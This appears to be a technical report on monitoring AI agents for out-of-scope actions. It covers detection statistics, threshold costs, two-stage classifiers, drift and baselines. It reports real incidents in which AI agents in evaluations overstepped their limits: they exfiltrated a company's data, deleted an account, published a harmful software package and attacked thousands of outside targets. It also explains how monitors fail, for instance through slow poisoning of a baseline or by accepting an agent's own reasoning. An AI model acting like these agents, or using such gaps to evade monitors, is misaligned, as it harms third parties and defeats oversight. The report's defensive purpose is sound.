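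Nobody has published a base rate for an agent like this one, but a study by Khodayari and colleagues allows a rough estimate for hijacking. They found injections on one page in 100,000, and these were followed at most 8% of the time. At those rates, if the agent opened 40 random public pages per session, at most one session in about 31,000 would be hijacked, or roughly one a month. But the agent keeps returning to the same 30 suppliers, so a planted review on one popular product page could affect dozens of sessions in a day after months without any. An attacker who targets purchasing agents would also raise the rate. Overreach may be far more common, since some coding agents overreached in more than a quarter of Qu and colleagues' trials. The same monitor could therefore have high precision for overreach and very low precision for hijacking.

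Published results look much weaker at realistic base rates. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963 for TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic's traces. If half of the test traces were harmless, these figures imply the 3.3% false alarm rate given earlier.

At one attack in 10,000 sessions, precision falls from 96.7% to

0.0001 × 0.963 / (0.0001 × 0.963 + 0.9999 × 0.033) = 0.3%.

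A detector with these rates would give the purchasing company about 33 false alarms a day and one correct alert every ten days. TraceAegis's alerts are still informative, since each one raises the probability of an attack about 29-fold, from 0.01% to 0.3%. But attacks are so rare that any given alert is probably false.

Tests with equal numbers of harmless and abnormal traces also lead developers to choose thresholds that are too low. *Trajectory Guard* uses the threshold with the highest F1 on a balanced validation set. For the invented monitor, this method would give a threshold of 5, with an F1 of 0.87 and about 100 false alarms a day. If F1 were calculated with one out-of-scope session in 1,000, the method would give a threshold of 12.

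The absence of an alert can also seem more reassuring than it is. With a threshold of 7 and one out-of-scope session in 1,000, a session without an alert has a 99.96% chance of being harmless, but that chance was already 99.9% before the monitor ran.

### How alarms add up over a session

False alarm rates for visits are much lower than those for sessions, because each session gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. If a share *f* of harmless visits raises an alert and the visits are independent, the share of harmless *n*-visit sessions with at least one false alarm is

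*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

About 0.5% of the purchasing agent's visits go to new sites. If each of these visits raised an alert, the monitor would flag about 18% (1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>) of the agent's 40-visit sessions. That is about 180 sessions a day, slightly fewer than the 200 daily visits to new sites, because some sessions would contain two or more such visits.

The independence assumption makes this figure too high, because visits to new sites tend to come in groups. If the 200 visits came in groups of four, there would be 50 groups, and the monitor would flag about 5% of sessions. The company can avoid the assumption by counting flagged sessions in its own records.

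| False alarm rate per visit | 10 visits | 40 visits | 200 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | >99.9% |

To keep false alarms to under 1% of 40-visit sessions, the monitor can wrongly flag only one in 4,000 harmless visits. The detector from Ning and colleagues, which wrongly flagged 6.8% of acceptable actions, would interrupt about 94% of such sessions.

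Blocks also add up in commercial use. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether potentially risky actions may run, so the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. This shows how a classifier that rarely blocks an action can still affect many sessions, though 10% is not a false alarm rate, because some of those blocks were presumably correct.

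The chance of detection also accumulates across visits. If a hijacked session contains five out-of-scope visits and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each, it will flag at least one 83% of the time. Independence is even less plausible here, because the five visits usually serve the same goal. A monitor that misses a stranger's address on the first order form will probably miss it on the second.

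### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 300 harmless traces and it raises no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *F*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent traces is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* = 300 and *F* = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For the purchasing company, that could mean anything from no false alarms to ten a day.

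The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 / *n*. If one session in 10,000 is out of scope and the detection rate is 65%, the false alarm rate has to be below 0.0065% for half of the alerts to be correct. Demonstrating this would take about 46,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, or 46 days of the company's work. If one false alarm occurred, the test would need to be longer.

The sessions also have to be varied. Ten thousand orders for the same gloves reveal little about how the detector treats a request for a microscope. For example, in a security test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Claude models running auto mode resisted all 720 attack attempts, made up of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But repetitions of one scenario probably give similar results, so a cautious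 calculation counts only the 72 scenarios, which raises the limit to about 4%.

Detection rates are harder to measure than false alarm rates because real out-of-scope actions are rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test with 10,000 of its employees' real actions and 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the employees' actions and missed 17% of the out-of-scope ones. With sampling error alone, the false alarm rate could be about 0.3% to 0.5% and the miss rate about 9% to 30%.

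The 52 actions also leave out overreach that nobody noticed, because an employee refused each one when it happened or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them. This figure is statistically more precise than the 17% miss rate for the 52 real actions, but it covers only artificial leaks. The gap between the two rates suggests that real overreach is harder to recognise.

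The purchasing company would have the same difficulty. If one session in 10,000 were out of scope, it would need 500,000 sessions to collect 50 real examples. It could check sessions that raised no alert, but even if one session in 1,000 were out of scope, with the threshold at 7, its reviewers would have to read about 2,800 of them to find one missed out-of-scope session. Staged sessions on test sites are therefore necessary, even though they differ from real ones.

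### Setting the threshold by cost

The earlier rule for pausing the agent, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), assumes that the company knows the probability that an action is out of scope. When it knows only the monitor's error rates, it can choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. If a missed action causes harm *H* and a false alarm costs *C*, the expected cost per check is

*b*(1 − *D*)*H* + (1 − *b*)*FC*.

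Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by Δ*D* and the false alarm rate by Δ*F*. This is worthwhile as long as the additional harm prevented exceeds the cost of the additional false alarms:

*b* × Δ*D* × *H* > (1 − *b*) × Δ*F* × *C*,

which rearranges to

Δ*D* / Δ*F* > (1 − *b*)*C* / (*bH*).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two thresholds. The company should keep lowering the threshold until the curve becomes too flat to satisfy the inequality.

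Suppose the monitor has the error rates in the ROC table and checks the session each time the agent is about to open a page or make a payment. One check in 1,000 involves an out-of-scope action, and a needless pause costs $10. For a $500 payment, the right side of the inequality is 20. Lowering the threshold from 12 to 9 gives a slope of 50, which is above 20, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it again to 7 gives a slope of only 12, so the company should stop at 9.

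The expected cost of 1,000 checks confirms this:

| Threshold | Reading an irrelevant page ($1 of harm) | Paying a stranger $500 | Paying a stranger $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | **$1** | $500 | $5,000 |
| 12 | $11 | $435 | $4,260 |
| 9 | $51 | **$375** | $3,300 |
| 7 | $300 | $475 | $2,050 |
| 5 | $999 | $1,074 | **$1,749** |
| 3 | $2,997 | $3,022 | $3,247 |

The cheapest policy is not to pause the agent when it is only reading a page. The company can still log the visit and check again before a payment. A page with payroll data or other confidential information would need a higher value of *H*, and so a lower threshold.

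A change in the base rate has much the same effect as a change in the harm. If only one payment in 10,000 were out of scope, pausing a $500 payment would cost more than it saved, even with a threshold of 12. The company could make false alarms cheaper by replacing the pause with a quick question to the employee. If the question cost $1, a threshold of 9 would again be best, provided the employee read it.

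The calculation leaves out the time needed to check correct alerts. Trębacz and colleagues include it in their account of code review. In their formula, a finding is worth reporting when the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. With *S* for the saving and *V* for the cost of checking, this gives

*p* > (*V* + *C*) / (*S* + *C*).

If a reviewer's time costs $20 per alert, the minimum probability for pausing a $500 payment rises from about 2% to 6%.

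OpenAI chose to let its code reviewer miss some problems to keep false alarms low, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which is a rough measure of how many were useful. For automated checks that help train models, Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems. No person has to read those false alarms, so *C* is much smaller.

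### Adding a second stage

A second detector can examine the sessions that the first one flags, as in Google's layered system. The monitor raises an alert only if both stages agree. Let *D*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>1</sub> be the first stage's detection and false alarm rates. The second stage then confirms a share *D*<sub>2</sub> of the out-of-scope sessions it receives and a share *F*<sub>2</sub> of the harmless ones. The combined rates are

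*D* = *D*<sub>1</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> and *F* = *F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>.

Precision rises whenever the second stage confirms a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones (*D*<sub>2</sub> > *F*<sub>2</sub>). But the combined system misses more attacks than the first stage alone unless *D*<sub>2</sub> is 100%.

Suppose the purchasing company sets the CUSUM threshold at 5 and sends the flagged sessions to an LLM judge, which upholds the flag on 90% of the out-of-scope sessions and 5% of the harmless ones.

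| With 1 out-of-scope session in 1,000 | False alarm rate | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alone, threshold 5 | 10% | 15% | 0.8% |
| CUSUM alone, threshold 9 | 0.5% | 65% | 6.5% |
| CUSUM at 5, then the judge | 0.5% | 23.5% | 13% |

The judge lowers the false alarm rate as much as raising the threshold to 9 would, but with far fewer missed attacks. The first stage can use a low threshold because its false alarms only add to the judge's review time.

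Anthropic designed auto mode with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| Measured on actions | Harmless actions flagged | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the second stage confirmed about 5% of the false flags and 89% of the correct ones. If one action in 1,000 were overreach, precision would rise from 1.1% to 17%, while the miss rate would increase two and a half times.

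Both stages receive the same input, the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the second stage can reuse the first stage's processing, which saves money. But if that input is insufficient, a second reading cannot fix the problem. In Anthropic's example, an agent cancels a job the user never named, and the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. With the same design, a monitor for the purchasing agent could not determine whether an unfamiliar delivery address came from the supplier's account page or from a planted review.

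In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning did not reliably correct this error.

#### When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying two published false alarm rates gives the combined rate only if the two stages err independently. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of all harmless sessions but 40% of those that the CUSUM has already flagged, because new suppliers trigger false alarms in both. The company might expect a combined false alarm rate of 0.5% (10% × 5%), but the actual rate would be 4% (10% × 40%). If one session in 1,000 is out of scope, precision would be about 2% instead of 13%. The company should therefore test the judge on sessions that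 the CUSUM has flagged, not on a random sample.

A system in which either of two checks can stop an action is also weaker when both checks make the same errors. Anthropic tested people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous one. The testers blocked 143 of these requests (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary use, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic sells the product that did better.

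Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers blocked six, or about 5%. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Commands that the classifier allowed apparently tended to look acceptable to people as well.

A second monitor can also repeat the agent's mistake if it relies on the agent's reasoning. An offline monitor that Anthropic ran on a transcript of an agent attacking real systems would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of pages, which protects it from this error but leaves it with less evidence.

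#### People as the second stage

The same arithmetic applies when the second stage is a person, except that a person's detection rate can fall as the number of alerts grows. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Too many false alarms from the first stage can therefore lead reviewers to stop fewer attacks.

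Reviewers may also dismiss correct alerts. When Anthropic checked the environments it uses to train its models, it found that people had sometimes marked real flaws as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. If the purchasing company's reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the two-stage monitor's correct alerts, the detection rate would fall from 76.5% to about 38%.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of waiting before responding when most alerts are false, because acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. Waiting for more evidence makes sense while the purchasing agent is reading pages, but not just before a payment, because the agent may complete the order before more evidence arrives.

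### False alarm rates of monitors in use

The best measurements from deployed agent monitors come from coding agents. OpenAI's Codex has a feature similar to auto mode, in which a second agent reviews any action that would go beyond a sandbox (a restricted environment). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists opening a new website in the agent's browser among the events that can trigger a review. It reports the reviewer's error rates for all requests together, not for website visits alone.

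| Monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of employees' real actions | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of artificial leaks |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of artificial overreach, 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |

The two rows are not directly comparable. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, probably often without much thought, so some of the approved requests that Codex's reviewer blocked may have been dangerous. The artificial injections also covered only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues added others, such as deleting or altering data, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They attribute most of the additional misses to attacks that the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block.

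The false alarm rate also depends on which actions the calculation includes. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed a review, and the reviewer blocked seven. Those seven are 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. The purchasing agent makes about 200 visits a day to new sites. If a reviewer checked each visit and wrongly blocked 0.9% of them, the company would have about two false alarms a day instead of 200. This estimate assumes the reviewer is as accurate with unfamiliar websites as with the mostly technical requests in OpenAI's data.

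These products can tolerate such error rates partly because a false alarm rarely ends the session. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries something safer, and auto mode asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found an acceptable alternative after four of the seven blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A web agent may have fewer alternatives, since an order form usually has only one button that places the order.

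Monitors that run after the fact can have much lower alert rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity across tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, but this does not establish its detection rate, because employees can report only what they notice.

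Hardening a classifier can reduce missed attacks but may also increase false alarms. Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the projects it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report whether the false alarm rate also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better information and how much from a stricter classifier.

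A high alert rate can also lead a company to leave a detector switched off. Anthropic does not use auto mode or its classifiers for hacking activity during cybersecurity evaluations, because they flag too much of what the models are supposed to do. When it later ran the hacking classifiers on three incidents from such evaluations, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each. Many of those turns came before the model reached the public internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. The classifiers would have prevented the incidents, but they would also have stopped the evaluations almost as soon as they began.

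## Keeping the baseline valid as agents and tasks change

A false alarm rate stays accurate only while the agent browses as it did when the company measured the rate. Drift is a gradual or sudden change in an agent's normal behaviour or in the work it receives. If the company does not update the baseline to match, the monitor either flags harmless sessions or stops flagging harmful ones.

New tasks are the most common reason a baseline stops being valid. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that compare the text of agents' replies. The researchers set a threshold that raised no alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When they changed the wording of the requests and the format of the sources, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

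Websites also change, which can alter what an agent does. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on successive versions of the same sites, and its shop pages average between 4.4 and 34.7 buttons, links and fields, depending on the version. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of sessions on unmodified sites contained the same action twice in a row, compared with 96.6% under the most disruptive change. A new prompt can also alter an agent's behavior, as in the experiment where a fixed browsing procedure halved the score of Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier.

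AI agents also drift because someone replaces the underlying model, sometimes without telling the customer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (addresses where providers offer a model) every hour for over four months and detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

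A model may change even if its version number stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used one dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. The researchers found a strong effect in May 2026 but none in eight repetitions in June. They infer that the model was silently updated, but this is a single case and OpenAI has not confirmed an update.

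### When the purchasing agent's model changes

Suppose the purchasing company uses a CUSUM threshold of 7, which produces false alarms in 3% of harmless sessions, or about 30 a day. It then switches to a new model that finds better prices by reading one more comparison page per session, just before the CUSUM peaks. The page scores 5, which is 2 more than the allowance of 3, so it raises the session's peak by 2.

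Any session that would previously have passed 5 now passes 7. In the company's earlier test, 10% of harmless sessions passed 5, so false alarms rise from 30 to 100 a day even though nothing is wrong. The table assumes that out-of-scope sessions shift by the same amount.

| Change in browsing | Change in highest CUSUM | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 65% |
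| One extra comparison page | +2 | 100 | 85% |
| Two extra comparison pages | +4 | 300 | 95% |
| A more direct route to the order | −2 | 5 | 35% |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous because nobody is likely to complain about it. Reviewers get fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement, but the monitor misses almost twice as many out-of-scope sessions.

If the new model reads one extra page, raising the threshold to 9 brings false alarms back to 30 a day. But a hijacked session that goes straight to a payment site may not include the extra page. If none of the out-of-scope sessions gained the 2 points from that page, the higher threshold would catch only 35% of them. The company has to stage out-of-scope sessions with the new model before relying on the new threshold. Comparing the delivery address with the employee's request still works, because that check does not use the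 baseline.

### Measurements of drift

No published study appears to follow a detector of out-of-scope browsing over time or through a change of model. The closest measurements come from other kinds of agent traces.

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) describes detectors trained to recognise backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger. The study used 1,198 agent traces from six models, and half of the traces contained an artificial backdoor. A detector trained on one model's traces was right 92.7% of the time on new traces from that model, but only 49.2% of the time on traces from the other models, which is no better than guessing.

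Timing was the least stable kind of evidence. Five of Sanna's ten timing features varied strongly between models, while none of the 15 features describing the order of steps did. Some of this variation may come from the providers' servers. Most of the comparisons were between different companies' models, so an upgrade within one family might affect the baseline less. But even the best result for any pair, between two OpenAI models, was only 54%.

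Smaller changes to an agent reduce detection accuracy less. When Naagarajan and Streif made a customer-service agent's choices more random but kept the old baseline, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Rebuilding the baseline from the changed agent's successful runs raised it to 0.814.

False alarms can rise much faster than AUROC falls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes an experiment that simulated new tools by gradually hiding the names of tools the detectors had learned. At a fixed threshold, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the rate for another, a small neural network that reads the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 74%. When the researchers also hid a random 20% of the names during training, the network's rate stayed between 5% and 7%. The purchasing company could likewise replace some site names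 with "unknown" when it trains a detector.

Detectors of AI-written text have a longer record of use through model changes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that detection collapsed between generations of models at thresholds allowing 0.5%, 1% and 5% false alarms. Browsing differs from text, but the result suggests that changing the threshold may not fix a detector trained on an older generation.

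*Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. That number comes from a simulation, so it is not evidence of how quickly deployed agents drift.

### Sliding windows and scheduled retraining

A sliding window builds the baseline from only the most recent days. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

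Suppose 1% of the new model's visits involve an action the old model never took. The table shows how the action's anomaly score falls as the window fills with the new model's sessions.

| Days since the replacement | 14-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 90 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

A shorter baseline window adapts faster but leaves out legitimate work that happens less often. With 14 days of data, the unusually large orders at the end of each month would look new every time.

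Scheduled retraining rebuilds the whole detector. Sanna recommends doing this every quarter and immediately after a major model update, but the company can only do the latter if it knows about the update. If unannounced changes occur at random at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues measured, 0.86 per year, the chance of at least one in a given quarter is 1 − e<sup>−0.86/4</sup>, or 19%. After such a change, the baseline would be stale for about six and a half weeks on average before the next retraining. The purchasing company's risk depends on its provider.

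Retraining can take very little compute. Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained their classifier for 14 models in about three seconds. Collecting and checking traces takes more work, though a basic baseline may need only a few. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, AUROC was 0.842 with 21 successful runs and 0.803 with three. Setting a threshold takes far more data, because with a target false alarm rate of 3%, 21 harmless sessions would on average include fewer than one above the threshold.

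Resetting only the threshold takes less work but is less effective. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tested detectors on unfamiliar domains after resetting their thresholds with 200 unlabelled traces. One detector's false alarm rate fell from 50% to 72%, depending on the domain, to an average of 22% to 31%. The neural network's detection rate dropped to 12% to 27%.

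### A baseline for each model version

The company can also keep a separate baseline for each model and use the one that matches the model that produced the session. Sanna achieved much of the same benefit with a single detector by adding the model's name as a feature, which raised accuracy across all six models to 90.6%, compared with 89.8% when training on all the models' traces without their names. Combining the votes of six single-model detectors gave only 62.8%, because most of them were unreliable on any given trace.

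Separate baselines prevent the new model's sessions from being judged by the old model's browsing. They also make it easy to return to an earlier version, whose baseline still exists. But each new version begins with a cold start, and the method fails if a provider changes the model without changing its name. The small difference between 90.6% and 89.8% suggests that the purchasing company could use a simpler policy of keeping the old sessions, adding the new ones and labeling both.

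### Replaying old tasks before release

Replaying past requests on the new model can reveal a change before it affects real orders. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure of the difference between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)],

where *x* is a request and *g*(*x*) is the type of outcome, such as acting, refusing or asking a person. If the company replays 500 requests on test copies of suppliers' sites and 40 end differently, *D* is 8%. It should also run the old model twice, because models behave somewhat randomly. If the old model's two runs differ on 6% of requests, chance explains most of the 8%.

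*D* can be zero even when the two models browse very differently. For example, both may order the right gloves, one after reading three pages and the other after reading 12. The company should therefore also compare the CUSUM values, and use the harmless replays to set a provisional threshold.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a gate that blocks an update until it passes such tests. *Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further, proposing to suspend the agent after any new model version until someone has rebuilt and validated its baseline. The purchasing company could then go a day or more without automated orders. It can avoid the interruption by running the old model in the meantime, if the provider still offers it. The test sites also need maintenance, because replays on outdated page designs are weak evidence of how the agent browses current sites.

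### Testing for a shift in the scores

The company can't run a replay before a change that nobody announces, so it also needs to watch the scores. The simplest test is to count alerts. The usual 30 false alarms a day have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4. A day with 100 alerts is 13 standard deviations above the average, so the company would notice the model replacement within a day. If the false alarm rate rose from 3% to 4%, the increase would take about three days to exceed three standard deviations.

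A permutation test can use all the scores, including those below the threshold. The monitor calculates the difference between the average CUSUM peak in last week's sessions and in today's. It then pools the sessions, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the difference after each split. If only 20 of 10,000 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.002, and chance is an unlikely explanation. With a cut-off of 0.01, a daily test would still raise three or four false warnings a year.

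Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to check directly whether the model has changed. They send it the letter "x", request one token (a word or part of a word) and record the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. In their experiments, the test could detect a single step of additional training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter service returned these probabilities. A positive result does not show whether the agent browses differently, so the company should treat it as a reason to replay old tasks.

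A shift in browsing scores can come from new work, a redesigned site or an attack on many sessions. Deployment records help distinguish these causes. Sharif's draft requires a signed event for each change of model or software, so that an abrupt shift without such an event raises an alert.

### Learning without absorbing bad behaviour

The faster a baseline adapts, the sooner harmful behaviour becomes part of it. This can happen by accident, for example if a faulty setting sends the agent to the wrong site every day. Someone can also cause it deliberately by introducing unwanted behaviour so gradually that each day resembles the one before.

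The damage bad sessions do depends on whether the baseline is built from whole runs or individual steps. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their trusted set until 30% of the set was failed runs. The AUROC of a detector that summarised each run's text as a whole fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A detector that used the model's internal activations at each step was unaffected, because most steps in a failed run are normal. However, these were ordinary failures, not ones chosen to mislead the detector.

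Rare steps are easier to contaminate. In the purchasing agent's Markov chain, the session that submitted two forms on a payment site scored 23.3. If ten such sessions entered that day's data unnoticed, the same session would score 17.4. The two steps that follow the first form would each fall from 4.75 points to 2.10, because the original record contained only 20 form submissions on outside sites.

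#### Reviewed training data

The most direct defence is to keep flagged sessions out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. Excluding them permanently would be a mistake, because the baseline would never include the harmless comparison pages that the new model visits. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a system for detecting drift in agents. Users mark its alerts as correct or false, and the system uses these labels to propose an update. It tests the old and proposed versions on the same examples before adopting the new one.

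The purchasing company could run this test with its 100 staged out-of-scope sessions. If the current baseline catches 65 and the proposed one catches 50, the company should delay the update. Reviewing 100 alerts a day at $20 each would cost $2,000 a day, but if most of them involve the same extra comparison page, a reviewer can check a sample and approve the pattern. The company should also review some unflagged sessions, because attacks missed there enter the baseline.

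#### Frozen reference baselines

A fixed reference baseline can reveal slow changes that a rolling baseline misses. Suppose the agent starts including more of the company's purchasing history in quotation forms, and the average amount it sends rises by 1 kilobyte a day. The monitor raises an alert when the day's average is more than 10 kilobytes above the baseline. A baseline fixed just before the rise began triggers an alert on the eleventh day. A baseline averaged over the previous seven days never triggers one, because it is never more than 4 kilobytes below the current day's average.

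Sharif combines a 24-hour baseline with a 90-day one and treats a large gap between them as a warning. The 90-day baseline also moves, so a slow enough change could shift both without opening a large gap. A frozen baseline built from reviewed sessions avoids this, but legitimate changes gradually make it outdated. The company should therefore treat a gap between it and current behavior as a reason to investigate, and freeze a new baseline after each approved release. Comparing the agent with similar agents gives another reference point, unless they all switch to the same new model.

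#### Limits on the speed of change

The company can also limit how far an automatic update may move the baseline. For example, it could require a review before any step's score falls by more than 1 point in a week, so the step's estimated probability could at most double each week without review. The drop from 4.75 to 2.10 would then take three weeks instead of one day, leaving time for someone to find the hijacked sessions. Counting each kind of step only once per session would also keep one long session from dominating the data.

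After a model replacement, the same limit would prolong the false alarms. The company could lift the limit for a new model that has passed the replay tests, but keep it for any shift that an approved change doesn't explain.

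## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported that agents had acted on real websites or computer systems outside their tasks during tests. Some of these agents had no permission to use the internet, some could use it to download tools, and one could open any public page. A list of permitted sites could have helped less with detection when an agent was allowed wider access.

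Only one case clearly involves a web agent, which sent a false tip to the police. In the others, agents reached outside sites while running commands and software tools in cybersecurity exercises. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tool calls and network traffic rather than page visits.

### Exercises with no internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told each model that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of the same kind.

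| Model | What it was meant to reach | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One machine in a simulated network | An outside organisation's machine, where it read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A fictional company's chat application | A real company with nearly the same name, and several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company's systems | The public registry of Python software, where it published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems |
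| Internal research model | A simulated target | About 9,000 outside targets, one of which it broke into |

A single fixed rule that raises an alert whenever the test machine connects to a public address would have caught all four incidents. No public addresses were permitted, so the rule needs no baseline or anomaly score.

In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at about action 1,816, began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841, and deleted an account at about action 1,911. An alert at first contact would have come about 25 actions before the download began and about 95 before the deletion.

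Nobody had set up such an alert, and neither company knew that the machines were connected. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. The purchasing company could run the same check before each batch of practice orders on the test copies of its suppliers' sites. The test machine would try to open a supplier's live page, and the batch would go ahead only if the page failed to load.

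#### The case that the first search missed

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

The fourth incident had happened in January. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI agents.

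Anthropic's search did not include the transcript of the January incident, so changing the threshold would not have found the incident. A detection rate applies only to the sessions the monitor receives. The purchasing company should therefore compare the number of sessions it started each day with the number in the monitor's records, and investigate any difference.

Reviewing only a sample of transcripts can also miss incidents. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reads 10% of its transcripts, an incident confined to one run, as three of Anthropic's four were, has a 90% chance of going unread. An incident that affects four runs, as the Opus 4.7 case did, still has a 66% chance (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

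### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

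Reviewing each flagged transcript for one minute would have taken a person about 153,000 hours. The four incidents involved seven runs. If each run left one transcript, about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched came from an incident. A search on this scale is therefore practical only if the second stage filters out nearly everything the first stage flags.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but it is weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

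The first stage also works only for agents that should not be online. An agent that browses the live web leaves web addresses in every transcript, so a search for addresses would flag all of its sessions.

### When the monitor reads the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was auto mode's classifier, which judges each action before it runs. Another was an offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a second-stage filter.

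| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (actions blocked) | 66% | 55% | 7% |
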